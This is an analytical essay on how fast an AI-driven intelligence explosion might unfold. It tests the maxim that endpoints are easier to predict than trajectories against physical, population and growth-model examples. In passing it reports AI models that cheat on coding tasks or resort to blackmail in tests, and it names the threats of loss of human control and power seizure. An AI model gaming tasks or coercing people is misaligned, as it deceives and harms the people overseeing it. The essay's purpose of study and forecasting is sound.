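# How fast an intelligence explosion would unfold, and whether its endpoint can be predicted

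## The claim and its three parts

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. I. J. Good, a British statistician, introduced the phrase in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could do the same again. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

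Good's argument establishes less than the word "explosion" suggests. A machine that can improve its own design might improve it only slightly, and the second improvement may be harder to find than the first. If each round of redesign yields half the gain of the round before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first. Good did not work out how the gains would change from one round to the next. He did think it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that has little bearing on whether an explosion will eventually happen.

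*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that can begin while people still do part of the work, whereas Good started from a single machine that outclasses everyone. AI systems take over some research tasks, which in effect enlarges the research workforce. The larger workforce produces better AI systems, which take over more tasks. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration so large that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. It concentrates on software (the data, algorithms, code and working methods that go into an AI system) because a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas manufacturing and construction usually delay better chips by years. How fast the loop runs depends on whether the workforce grows quickly enough to make up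 for new ideas getting harder to find.

For most of the sixty years since Good's paper, an intelligence explosion was a speculative subject. By September 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, in which the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic's systems completed a much smaller share of its research and development with only high-level human supervision, 26% in August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Even so, some of the people now writing about an explosion would be in a position to start one. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, as well as academics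 such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They think the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close to it.

### Arrival, takeoff and singularity

People who argue about the future of AI often conflate two forecasts. One is about arrival, or when AI will be able to do AI research as well as people do. The other is about takeoff, the period from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability. Someone may expect the first such system in 2028 and then a decade of gradual improvement, because experiments take time and chips are scarce. Someone else may expect a takeoff of only a few months, but not before 2050. Both positions are coherent, and evidence that settled the arrival date would leave most of the disagreement about takeoff unresolved.

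The trajectory of an intelligence explosion covers when it starts, how fast it goes, and in what order new capabilities arrive. Its start, called the onset, is the moment from which AI progress feeds on itself strongly enough to keep accelerating. The onset need not coincide with any announcement or product, or with the day the last human researcher becomes unnecessary.

"Singularity" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, a mathematical model has a singularity when some quantity in it goes to infinity at a finite date. Steady exponential growth never does this, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite however many years pass. But if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doubling times add up to two years, and the quantity goes to infinity at that point. No physical quantity can do that, so a growth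 model of AI that has a singularity must stop describing the world before that date. An intelligence explosion does not require a singularity. Progress that packed five years of advances into six months and then levelled off would count as an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, even though every quantity would stay finite.

The loose sense comes from futurists. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised it in a 1993 essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity". He used "singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and chose the word because he thought our usual ways of predicting events would stop working after that.

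### The comment and the request for a proof

The argument comes from LessWrong, an internet forum whose members have debated the dangers of advanced AI since 2009. In *One person's worth of mental energy for AI doom aversion jobs*, Lorec asked the forum's readers in 2024 where a person with no degree and no employment record could best work against an AI catastrophe. In the discussion, somebody linked a 2023 blog post by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) would arrive. A commenter who put about 95% on AGI by 2028 thought Benson-Tilsen was quite wrong about the speed and proposed a dialogue. The wary reply was that there would not be much point if the commenter was just going to claim to know how to build AGI and then refuse to tell.

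The comment followed some time before the middle of November 2024. It opened with a maxim in quotation marks, "Endpoints are easier to predict than trajectories", and classed an eventual singularity as such an endpoint. The commenter added that, on our current trajectory, whoever brings about the singularity may not know this until afterwards. Someone replied, "According to…? Can you link the proof?", but nobody in the thread did.

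The comment makes more sense in context. It followed a complaint about people who say AGI is near but won't explain how to build it. If even the eventual builder may not know in advance that a given piece of work will produce AGI, a forecaster can hardly be expected to explain how to build it. That is a decent answer to the complaint, but it doesn't show that the singularity is coming, as the person who asked for a proof rightly noticed. Proof was perhaps too much to ask, since no forecast of this kind can be proved, but a reason would have been enough.

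The quotation marks suggest that the commenter was repeating a known saying. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from smarter-than-human AI, has a close variant, that the journey is harder to predict than the destination. He gives the example of spaceflight, where it is easier to predict from physics that humans will one day send a probe to the Moon than to predict the year, or what rockets will be able to do in five years.

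Bensinger brings up the saying to explain a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. As Bensinger understands it, Christiano expected progress to be fairly smooth and to get smoother as more money entered the field, which is a forecast of the trajectory. Yudkowsky claimed to know something about where the field would end up, but claimed no special knowledge of how it would change from month to month or year to year. So the saying began, or was at least largely used, as a defence against the criticism that people with strong views about the outcome should be able to predict what happens next.

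### What has to be true

The LessWrong comment contains three claims, and an argument for one of them does not carry over to the others.

1. A claim about forecasting in general: the end state of a process is easier to predict than the path to it.
2. A claim about AI: an eventual singularity is an end state of this predictable sort.
3. A claim about recognition: the person who brings it about need not know until it has happened.

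The claim about forecasting is true of many processes, but not all. Meteorologists, for example, can predict where a hurricane will be tomorrow much better than where it will be in ten days. The question is therefore what the processes that fit the claim have in common, and whether AI development shares it. The claim is also only comparative. A forecaster who gives some endpoint a 60% chance and no particular path more than 5% has found the endpoint easier to predict, but is still far from certain of it.

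The word "eventual" sets no date for the claim about AI, so no uneventful year can disprove it. That makes it safer than Good's prediction for the twentieth century, but less useful to anyone who has to make a decision. In the strict sense of "singularity", there is nothing to predict, because no real quantity becomes infinite. In Vinge's sense, the word means a point beyond which prediction fails. The commenter could sensibly predict that such a point will arrive, but that would give no information about what comes after it. The most natural charitable reading is that an intelligence explosion will happen sooner or later.

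The claim about recognition is the hardest to pin down. Taken literally, "may not know" is very weak, because it is true if there is any realistic way for a developer to be taken by surprise. A stronger version, that the developer will probably not know, would matter much more and would need evidence about what developers actually measure. The claim also depends on what has to be over before the developer finds out. If it is only the onset, the developer might learn of the explosion a few weeks late, with most of it still to come. If it is the whole process, the developer finds out only after the explosion has ended. Chan and colleagues do not assume that anyone will notice the onset unaided, and they ask for reporting on how much of the research AI systems contribute and how fast AI is improving, partly so that governments and auditors could detect the onset.

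The commenter's first point is in slight tension with the last. Whether a developer will see the explosion coming is a fact about its trajectory, and trajectories are supposed to be hard to predict. That difficulty doesn't show that the developer would miss the explosion, because failing to predict an event is different from failing to notice it. People in a city notice an earthquake at once, even though seismologists cannot predict the day it will happen. A developer also has internal data that outside forecasters lack.

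The claims can therefore be true or false in nearly any combination. End states might be easier to forecast in chemistry and astronomy, while in AI everything depends on early accidents. An explosion might be a sound long-range prediction even if the company that set it off had planned it for two years and monitored it as it happened. Or a company might accidentally set off an explosion that no one had good grounds to expect, in which case the claim about recognition would be right but the claim about prediction would have no support.

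### What counts as the endpoint

"Endpoint" can mean at least three things in this debate, and a forecast that is reasonable for one may be reckless for another.

The least demanding part is that an explosion happens at all. Like Bensinger's Moon probe, this is a single yes-or-no event with an open date. It still depends on what people do. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives MIRI's objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. An organisation with that aim cannot regard the explosion as fixed in the way that a cup of coffee's final temperature is. Its forecast is conditional on development going ahead. The LessWrong commenter included a similar condition, "on our current trajectory", but applied it only to the point about recognition.

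A second meaning is the capability level at which the process stops. An explosion might stop a little above the level of the best human researchers, or it might continue until it reached limits set by physics. Someone could be confident that an explosion will occur without knowing where in this range it would end. Good's argument doesn't specify this level either, since "far behind" only places human intelligence below the machine's.

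The third part is the outcome for people, which is what most people in this debate care about. Good kept it separate from the explosion itself. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. MIRI is much less tentative. Duleba writes that nothing short of a shutdown will prevent misaligned smarter-than-human AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) from destroying humanity. Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but could also end in a loss of human control over AI or in a small group seizing power. They call all these effects uncertain.

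They also give the example of AI that is capable in biology, which could arrive before or after there are adequate safeguards against its misuse. The danger is greater if it arrives before. The order of events is part of the trajectory, and here it helps determine how things turn out for people. Anyone who says that this outcome is easier to predict than the trajectory has to explain why such differences would not change it.

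## When an endpoint is easier to forecast than the path to it

Most forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach. A share price that randomly rises or falls by about 1% a day will typically be about 10% away from where it started after a hundred days and 20% away after four hundred. The daily moves partly cancel, but never enough to make a distant price easier to forecast than tomorrow's. An endpoint can be easier to forecast than the path to it only if something about the process offsets the errors that accumulate along the way.

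### Many paths to the same place

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares give the example of an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the ice will almost certainly melt.

Numbers make the forecast more precise. If 20 grams of ice at 0°C is dropped into 200 grams of water at 60°C and no heat escapes, melting the ice takes about 6,700 joules, which cools the warm water by 8 degrees. Mixing in the meltwater then brings the glass to about 47°C. This final temperature doesn't depend on the shape of the cube, and stirring changes only how soon the glass reaches it.

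This works because the differences between paths shrink. Suppose the gap between a cup of tea's temperature and the room's halves every ten minutes. Two cups that start 32 degrees apart will be 1 degree apart after fifty minutes, so a forecaster who mixes them up will be only 1 degree out by then. Uncertainty about the share price grows instead, because each day's move adds to it and nothing reduces it.

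However, the forecast works only if the system has a single resting place. A marble balanced on the ridge of a roof will certainly come down, but a slight breeze can determine which side it falls on. The forecaster also has to know the quantities that fix the result. If the glass held 200 grams of ice instead of 20, the same water would have only enough heat to melt about 150 grams, and the glass would settle at 0°C with ice still floating in it. The forecast also fails if someone interferes, for example by putting the glass in the freezer.

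Yudkowsky and Soares also give the example of a lottery ticket. Unlike the ice cube, a lottery has no resting state to settle into, but nearly all the possible draws leave the ticket worthless. Someone who picks six numbers out of 49 has about one chance in 14 million of matching all six, however they choose them. That forecast depends on the draws being equally likely, so counting the possible endings of a process isn't enough to predict its outcome without knowing how probable each one is.

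Climate is another example like the ice cube, except that the predictable part is an average. Weather forecasts lose most of their value after about two weeks, because small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow. Climate is the average of the weather over decades, and it depends largely on how much energy the Earth absorbs and gives off. Nobody can tell in January whether it will rain in London on 14 July, but July will be warmer than January because the Earth's tilt gives the city more sunlight then. A climate forecast for 2100 is also conditional on how much carbon dioxide people emit in the meantime.

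### A ceiling found by other means

If a process grows until something stops it, a forecaster who knows where it will stop can ignore much of how it gets there. A heat engine that takes in steam at 600 kelvin and gives off its waste heat at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of the heat into work. That limit follows from a principle that Sadi Carnot published in 1824, and a chart of how engines had improved up to then would not have revealed it.

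The standard equation for growth under a ceiling comes from the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst. He argued, as Yakovenko (2025) recounts in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, that exponential growth must slow down and eventually stop because resources run out. In his logistic equation,

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K),

N is the size of a population, g is its growth rate while it is still small, and K is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity. Suppose a forecaster knows that K is 100 and that the population starts at 1, but knows only that g is between 5% and 20% a year. The population will level off at 100 at either rate, but it will reach half that size after 23 years at the fast rate and after 92 years at the slow one.

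We have to learn K, the ceiling, from something other than the growth curve, as a later example will show. To predict the endpoint from K, we also need the process to reach that ceiling. Real engines fall short of Carnot's limit, partly because an engine that attained it would have to run infinitely slowly. A limit therefore rules out everything above it but doesn't show how close the process will get. For AI, both the limit and how close AI would get to it are in dispute.

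### A chance that returns every year

An event can also become nearly certain because it has so many chances to happen. Its hazard is the rate at which it occurs among cases where it has not occurred yet. With a constant hazard of 5% a year, the chance that the event has happened by year *t* is 1 − e^(−0.05*t*), which reaches 99.3% at 100 years. The date is still hard to predict. A range with a 90% chance of containing it, and a 5% chance of missing it on either side, runs from about 1 year to 60.

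On these numbers, the question "will it have happened by then?" is hardest to answer for a date 14 years away, when the odds are about even, and gets easier for dates after that. No is a fairly safe answer for next year, and yes becomes steadily safer beyond 14 years. A commenter in the discussion of Duleba's strategy post gave a real example, taken from a projection that the Gulf Stream will collapse before 2095, most likely around 2050. He put the chance that the current still exists in 2040 at about 60%, and the chance that it will be gone by 2100 at over 95%. He admitted to stretching the projection's confidence interval a little, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

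All of this requires that the hazard not fall too quickly. Suppose it starts at 5% a year but declines by 5% a year, perhaps because people lose interest or run out of approaches to try. The yearly hazards then add up to 1 over all future time instead of infinity, so the chance that the event ever happens is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

| Chance that the event has happened | Constant hazard | Decaying hazard |
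|---|---|---|
| after 5 years | 22% | 20% |
| after 20 years | 63% | 47% |
| after 60 years | 95% | 61% |
| after 100 years | 99.3% | 63% |
| ever | 100% | 63% |

After five years the two columns are only 2 percentage points apart. An observer would need a great many comparable cases to tell from experience which column applies, and AI provides only one. The near-certainty in the first column comes from the assumption about later decades, and the first five years provide almost no evidence for that assumption.

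A rival event can also lower the eventual chance. If there is also a 5% yearly hazard of something that permanently rules out the first event, the eventual chance drops to 50%. With a rival hazard of 1%, it drops to 83%.

Much of the confidence in an eventual intelligence explosion rests on this kind of argument. Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage that *Book Review* reproduces, consider it relatively easy to predict that people will eventually do what the laws of physics allow. A commenter on the MIRI post made a similar point about flight. Because birds fly, Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would too, about four centuries before they did. He was right, even though his flapping machines didn't work. Similarly, human brains show that matter can be intelligent, and it would be odd if they were as intelligent as matter can get.

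If an event is possible, it has some chance of happening in any given year while people keep trying to bring it about, but they may stop trying. American engineers began work in 1958 on Project Orion, a spaceship driven by nuclear explosions, and found no law of physics that ruled it out. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space made it illegal to test. The project ended in 1965, and nobody has built such a ship since. MIRI wants a treaty to stop frontier AI development in the same way.

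### What early growth hides

If the forecaster doesn't know the ceiling, it can be hard to infer from early growth. Two populations both start at 1 and grow at 10% a year while they are small, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. Both reach 5 after about 16 years, less than half a year apart. The first is then growing at 9.5% a year and the second at 9.995%, a relative difference of about 5%. Someone who can measure growth rates only to within a few percent, which is good accuracy for most social statistics, cannot be sure which population has the higher ceiling.

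| Years after reaching 5 | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.53 |
| 20 | 28 | 37 |
| 40 | 74 | 266 |
| 80 | 99 | 5,986 |
| in the end | 100 | 10,000 |

A forecaster who picks the wrong ceiling will be off by about half a percent on next year's population and by a factor of 100 on the final one. More data would help, but the useful data come late. The smaller population's growth rate doesn't fall to half its original value until the population reaches 50, nearly thirty years after it passed 5. By then, half its total growth is over.

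So the saying fails here because the forecaster has only the trend to work from, even though the process has a definite endpoint and follows a simple law.

### The population singularity of 2026

The best-known attempt to predict an endpoint from a trend is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*. It predicted that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

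They knew the logistic equation but chose not to use it. They wrote that it fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes because creatures that cannot communicate have to compete, so each extra one makes life harder for the rest. But people, they argued, can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive and fed. The growth rate per person would then rise with the number of people. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, agrees that the logistic equation describes small communities fairly well and the long history of world population badly.

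If the growth rate per person is proportional to *N* raised to the power 1/*k*, the population follows

N = C/(t₀ − t)^k,

which goes to infinity at the date *t*₀. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the three constants to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They got a *t*₀ of 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, a *C* of 179 billion and a *k* of 0.99. With *k* so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, and the population doubles each time half of the remaining period has gone by. The estimates deviated from the curve by only about 7%. The precise day was a joke, as Yakovenko points out, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

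The paper also claims that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the uncertainty had shrunk to about 10 years, and the extrapolation reached only 4% beyond the period the data covered. These figures measure how well the date can be estimated if the equation holds all the way to the end. They don't show whether it will hold, even though the estimates seem to close in on one date, as in the cooling cups example.

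For a long time the forecast did very well. Stuart Umpleby, who followed it for decades, titled his 1987 note in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. For the middle of 2023, however, the formula gives about 54 billion people, while Yakovenko's figure is 8.06 billion. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that world population was still finite a month before the date.

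The growth rate departed from the forecast long before the total did. In 1994, when the total was on target, the formula required growth of about 3% a year, but actual growth was about 1.5% and falling. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, date the peak of the growth rate to 1970. The total was still on target only because population had grown faster than the formula required in the years after 1960, building up a surplus that the later slowdown then used up. This may partly explain why researchers disagree about when the trend broke. Golosovsky dates the start of the departure from the hyperbola to 1960, *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes the divergence as evident from the late 1970s, and Yakovenko sees it only after 2000.

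The endpoint was always less certain than the margin of 5.5 years suggested. Johansen and Sornette put the singularity at 2052, give or take 10 years. Yakovenko's fit to the data from 1700 onwards gives 2030, and *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) gives 2037. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well with a slightly different exponent, a *k* of 1.17. All of these curves pass close to the same historical figures, but their dates differ by up to some seventy years.

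Since population cannot become infinite, Yakovenko modifies his curve so that it peaks, also in 2030, at 8.23 billion people. The United Nations, which builds its projections from birth and death rates, expected in 2024 that population would peak in the 2080s at more than 10 billion. Yakovenko's modified curve fits the data very well, but so did von Foerster's, and a good fit up to 2023 is weak evidence about a later peak.

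The trend depended on a feedback loop, described in *1960* (Alexander, 2019), in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. The trend broke because this loop stopped working when population growth slowed in the 1960s. More technology still made people richer, but richer people had fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had recognized that the trend was vulnerable to changes in birth rates. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to a little over two children, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Birth rates later fell in most of the world without one.

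Even if the feedback had held, the equation would have failed before the date it predicted. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) analyses a growth model in which von Foerster's hyperbola is an approximation that holds while the feedback is weak. Near the singularity the feedback becomes strong and the approximation fails, so the forecast relies on the equation where it is least reliable.

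Alexander suggests that AI might restart the loop, because money could then produce more researchers without waiting for people to be born and grow up. Li and colleagues remark that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. If AI does restart the loop, the history of population growth is a reason to watch each link in it at least as closely as the overall growth rate.

### Whether the saying shields a theory from tests

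After MIRI published its communications strategy on 29 May 2024, the researcher Matthew Barnett complained in the comments that its staff rarely predict anything distinctive about the years before the catastrophe they expect, which makes their theory look unfalsifiable. He knew Yudkowsky's answer, that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points, but said it "seems like a cop-out". Events further in the future are normally harder to forecast, and he saw no good reason why AI would be an exception.

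Another commenter replied that the pattern is ordinary, since people can make reasonable predictions of the climate in 2100 but can't predict the weather two months ahead. Barnett answered that this compares an average with a single day. In a like-for-like comparison, the nearer date is easier to predict. Weather is easier to predict three days ahead than ten, and the climate of 2040 is easier to predict than the climate of 2100.

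Barnett has the stronger argument on climate. The example shows that averages can be easier to forecast than details, but the greater distance in time is not what makes them easier. He is wrong, though, if he means that looking further ahead never helps. In the discussion he accepted that it does in chemistry, where there are strong reasons to expect a reaction to settle into an equilibrium. It also helps with the hazard, where the same yes-or-no question is easier to answer for year 60 than for year 14.

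Another, stronger objection to how people use the saying is that a theory that is right about a late event usually has some consequences for earlier ones. Climate scientists who forecast 2100 also forecast 2040 and 2070, and their forecast for 2100 would look suspicious if they didn't. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where in the sky it will be next month. Critics may therefore fairly ask what a theory implies about earlier events, but not for predictions of whatever they are curious about. MIRI need not forecast next year's benchmark scores unless its argument depends on them.

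Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whose views are a milder version of MIRI's, objected to the word "unfalsifiable" because he thinks a theory can be unfalsifiable only in relation to another theory. If a pessimist and an optimist expect the same observations until some date, nothing seen before then favours either view, and the optimist's is just as untestable as the pessimist's. *Falsifiability is not symmetric. Consider two theories* replies that observation could disprove a theory that the sky is not green, but not a theory that it may or may not be green, so only the second is unfalsifiable.

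The two positions are closer than they look once each theory assigns probabilities to what we might observe. If the noncommittal theory gives green and blue skies equal probability, seeing a blue sky doubles the odds in favour of the theory that had ruled out green. A theory compatible with every observation loses ground only to a rival that made a more specific prediction and was right. Where no such rival exists, Kokotajlo's point holds, and both sides keep whatever confidence they had beforehand, which is a problem for anyone who claims to be very sure.

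Years without the predicted event are also evidence, so a forecast with no date can gradually lose credibility even though no single year refutes it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that an event has a constant hazard of 5% a year and that it is impossible. After 20 years without the event, their credence in the first view should fall to 27%, and after 60 years to under 5%. The forecast avoids this only if its holder keeps adjusting the hazard so that the uneventful years were to be expected.

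Barnett renewed the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which says that a theory of deep learning that makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI, and none about earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable". The three run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer. Their own essay also shows that the charge is not quite accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from present systems, including models that cheat on coding tasks or resort to blackmail in tests, and claim that their theory predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is human rather than alien. The two sides are therefore disagreeing about which view the evidence favours, which they could not do if no evidence could count for or against the theory.

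The saying is therefore a valid defence only when the forecaster names the mechanism that makes the endpoint predictable and shows that its conditions hold. For the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen some day, the mechanism is the accumulating hazard. People can check its conditions now by looking at whether companies keep investing, whether the research keeps producing results, and whether governments are moving towards a ban. A forecast of the capability level at which the explosion stops needs a ceiling, supported by evidence from outside the growth curve. Without that, it repeats von Foerster's mistake.

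The outcome for people is harder to fit to this pattern. Barnett said in 2024 that he had yet to see a compelling argument for an equilibrium that depends very little on how people develop the technology. The comparison with a chess engine, whose victory is easier to predict than its moves, is an attempt at such an argument.

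## The feedback loop and what sets its pace

World population stopped following von Foerster's curve when one link in its feedback loop failed. The loop behind an intelligence explosion has two links: research labour improves software, and better software adds to research labour. The gain at each link determines whether and how quickly progress accelerates.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for software quality, or how much an AI system achieves per unit of computing power, and E for the effective amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues assume that

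dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation of this form in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across a whole economy. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers speed up improvement. Doubling the workforce doubles the rate of improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Jones took λ to be at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

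The exponent β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Suppose β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size. If software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that 18. Progress stays exponential only if the workforce keeps growing.

Under full automation, AI systems supply all the research labour, so E depends on A. If software improvements make AI systems cheaper to run, then twice the software quality lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the improvements instead yield more capable systems from the same amount of training, the researchers become better but not more numerous. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the quality is then also worth doubling the workforce, and they concede that this may be wrong. Either way E = kA for some constant k, and the equation becomes

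dA/dt = c·A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β and c = k^λ.

The growth rate of A is therefore c·A^ε. If ε is positive, growth speeds up as software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If ε is zero, growth is exponential, and if ε is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last. Researchers usually state the condition for acceleration, ε > 0, in the equivalent form r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

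When a research workforce grows at a steady rate, software quality eventually grows r times as fast, so with an r of 2 it doubles twice each time the workforce doubles. In a fully automated laboratory, doubling software quality also doubles the workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling of the workforce therefore leads to more than one further doubling, and the loop speeds up.

This model describes an increase in labour rather than intelligence, and Ord suggests calling the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would if that helped more.

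### Ten times faster after 17 months

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes ε 0.39 and r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

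For the growth rate to increase tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. They round this up to nine doublings, which take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

| Doublings completed | Length of the latest doubling (months) | Months since full automation | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
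| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 times |

The acceleration is modest for most of this period. After ten months, progress is a little more than twice as fast as at the start, and the last four doublings together take just over three months. At a constant pace, nine doublings would take 40 months, so the loop produces a little over three years of progress in about a year and a half.

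If the equation held indefinitely, software quality would become infinite soon afterwards. Li and colleagues calculate that this would happen after 19.0 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the growth rate at the starting moment, it would happen after 16.65 months, which is earlier than Chan and colleagues' date for a tenfold speed-up.

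The choice of r matters more. With β unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes 31 months if r is 1.2 and under 9 months if r is 1.9. Knowing r would still not be enough to determine the pace, because the speed depends on ε, the difference between λ and β, and r is only their ratio. If λ were 1 and β were 0.72, r would still be 1.39, but ε would fall to 0.28 and the tenfold speed-up would take 23 months.

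### Where the estimates of r come from

The values of λ and β are averages of estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research institute Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. In each field, they used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast the field's software had become more efficient.

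The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.069 to 3.212, which is entirely above the threshold of 1, though only just. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, one interval runs from 0.727 to 2.094 and the other from 0.380 to 2.708. Even if the method is sound, an r below 1 is therefore quite possible in those two fields.

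The average λ of 1.40 is suspicious. It exceeds Jones's maximum of 1, and would mean that doubling the number of researchers overnight makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The likely reason is that the data contain little information about λ on its own. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software in each field, so they assumed that software improved at a constant rate. Under that assumption, the ratio of the two growth rates determines r, but many pairs of λ and β fit almost equally well. The evidence on whether progress would accelerate is therefore better than the evidence on how fast it would do so.

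They also tried a method that does not rely on counting papers. Using figures for OpenAI from late 2022 onwards, they estimated that its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the software efficiency of language models grew 3-fold. They guessed that computing power makes up two-thirds of the research input and staff one-third. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the weighted average of the logarithms of input growth gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

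Chan and colleagues start their calculation from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is faster than the 7.6 months implied by threefold growth a year. If the first doubling took 7.6 months, the tenfold speed-up would come after 29 months instead of 17. But changing the assumed speed of past progress also changes r. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the estimate of r from OpenAI's data would rise to about 1.6, because the same inputs would have produced more progress.

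There are good reasons to think the estimates are too high. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains that researchers attribute to better software may have come from more chips. The transformer, for example, the design behind today's language models, greatly improves performance in large training runs but helps relatively little in small ones. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower if the supply of chips grew slowly or not at all, which is the situation the model describes.

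Other omissions make the estimates too low. Language models have borrowed ideas from computer vision and universities, and Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research at the AI companies. If so, including it would mean that slower growth in inputs produced the same progress, which implies a higher r. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways to use tools. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, gains in capability are worth more than the equation allows.

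More fundamentally, the equation was designed for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI systems of expert ability cost no more to run than today's. Such companies employ only thousands of researchers. With a λ of 1.40, a workforce a thousand times larger would immediately make progress about 16,000 times faster. Chan and colleagues avoid this absurd result by starting from today's pace, but nobody knows how large the initial jump would be. As Ho and Whitfill point out, even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

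### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and an explosion driven by software alone would have to happen with roughly the chips that already exist. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power as before.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power in research. Economists often describe it with a formula in which labour L and computing power K combine into a total research effort

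F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips if ρ is positive, but not if ρ is negative. In the negative case, starting from K = L = 1, unlimited labour raises F only to 2^(1/|ρ|), because the labour term vanishes. With a ρ of −1 the maximum is 2. With a ρ of −0.2 it is 2^5 = 32, in line with the roughly 30-fold limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

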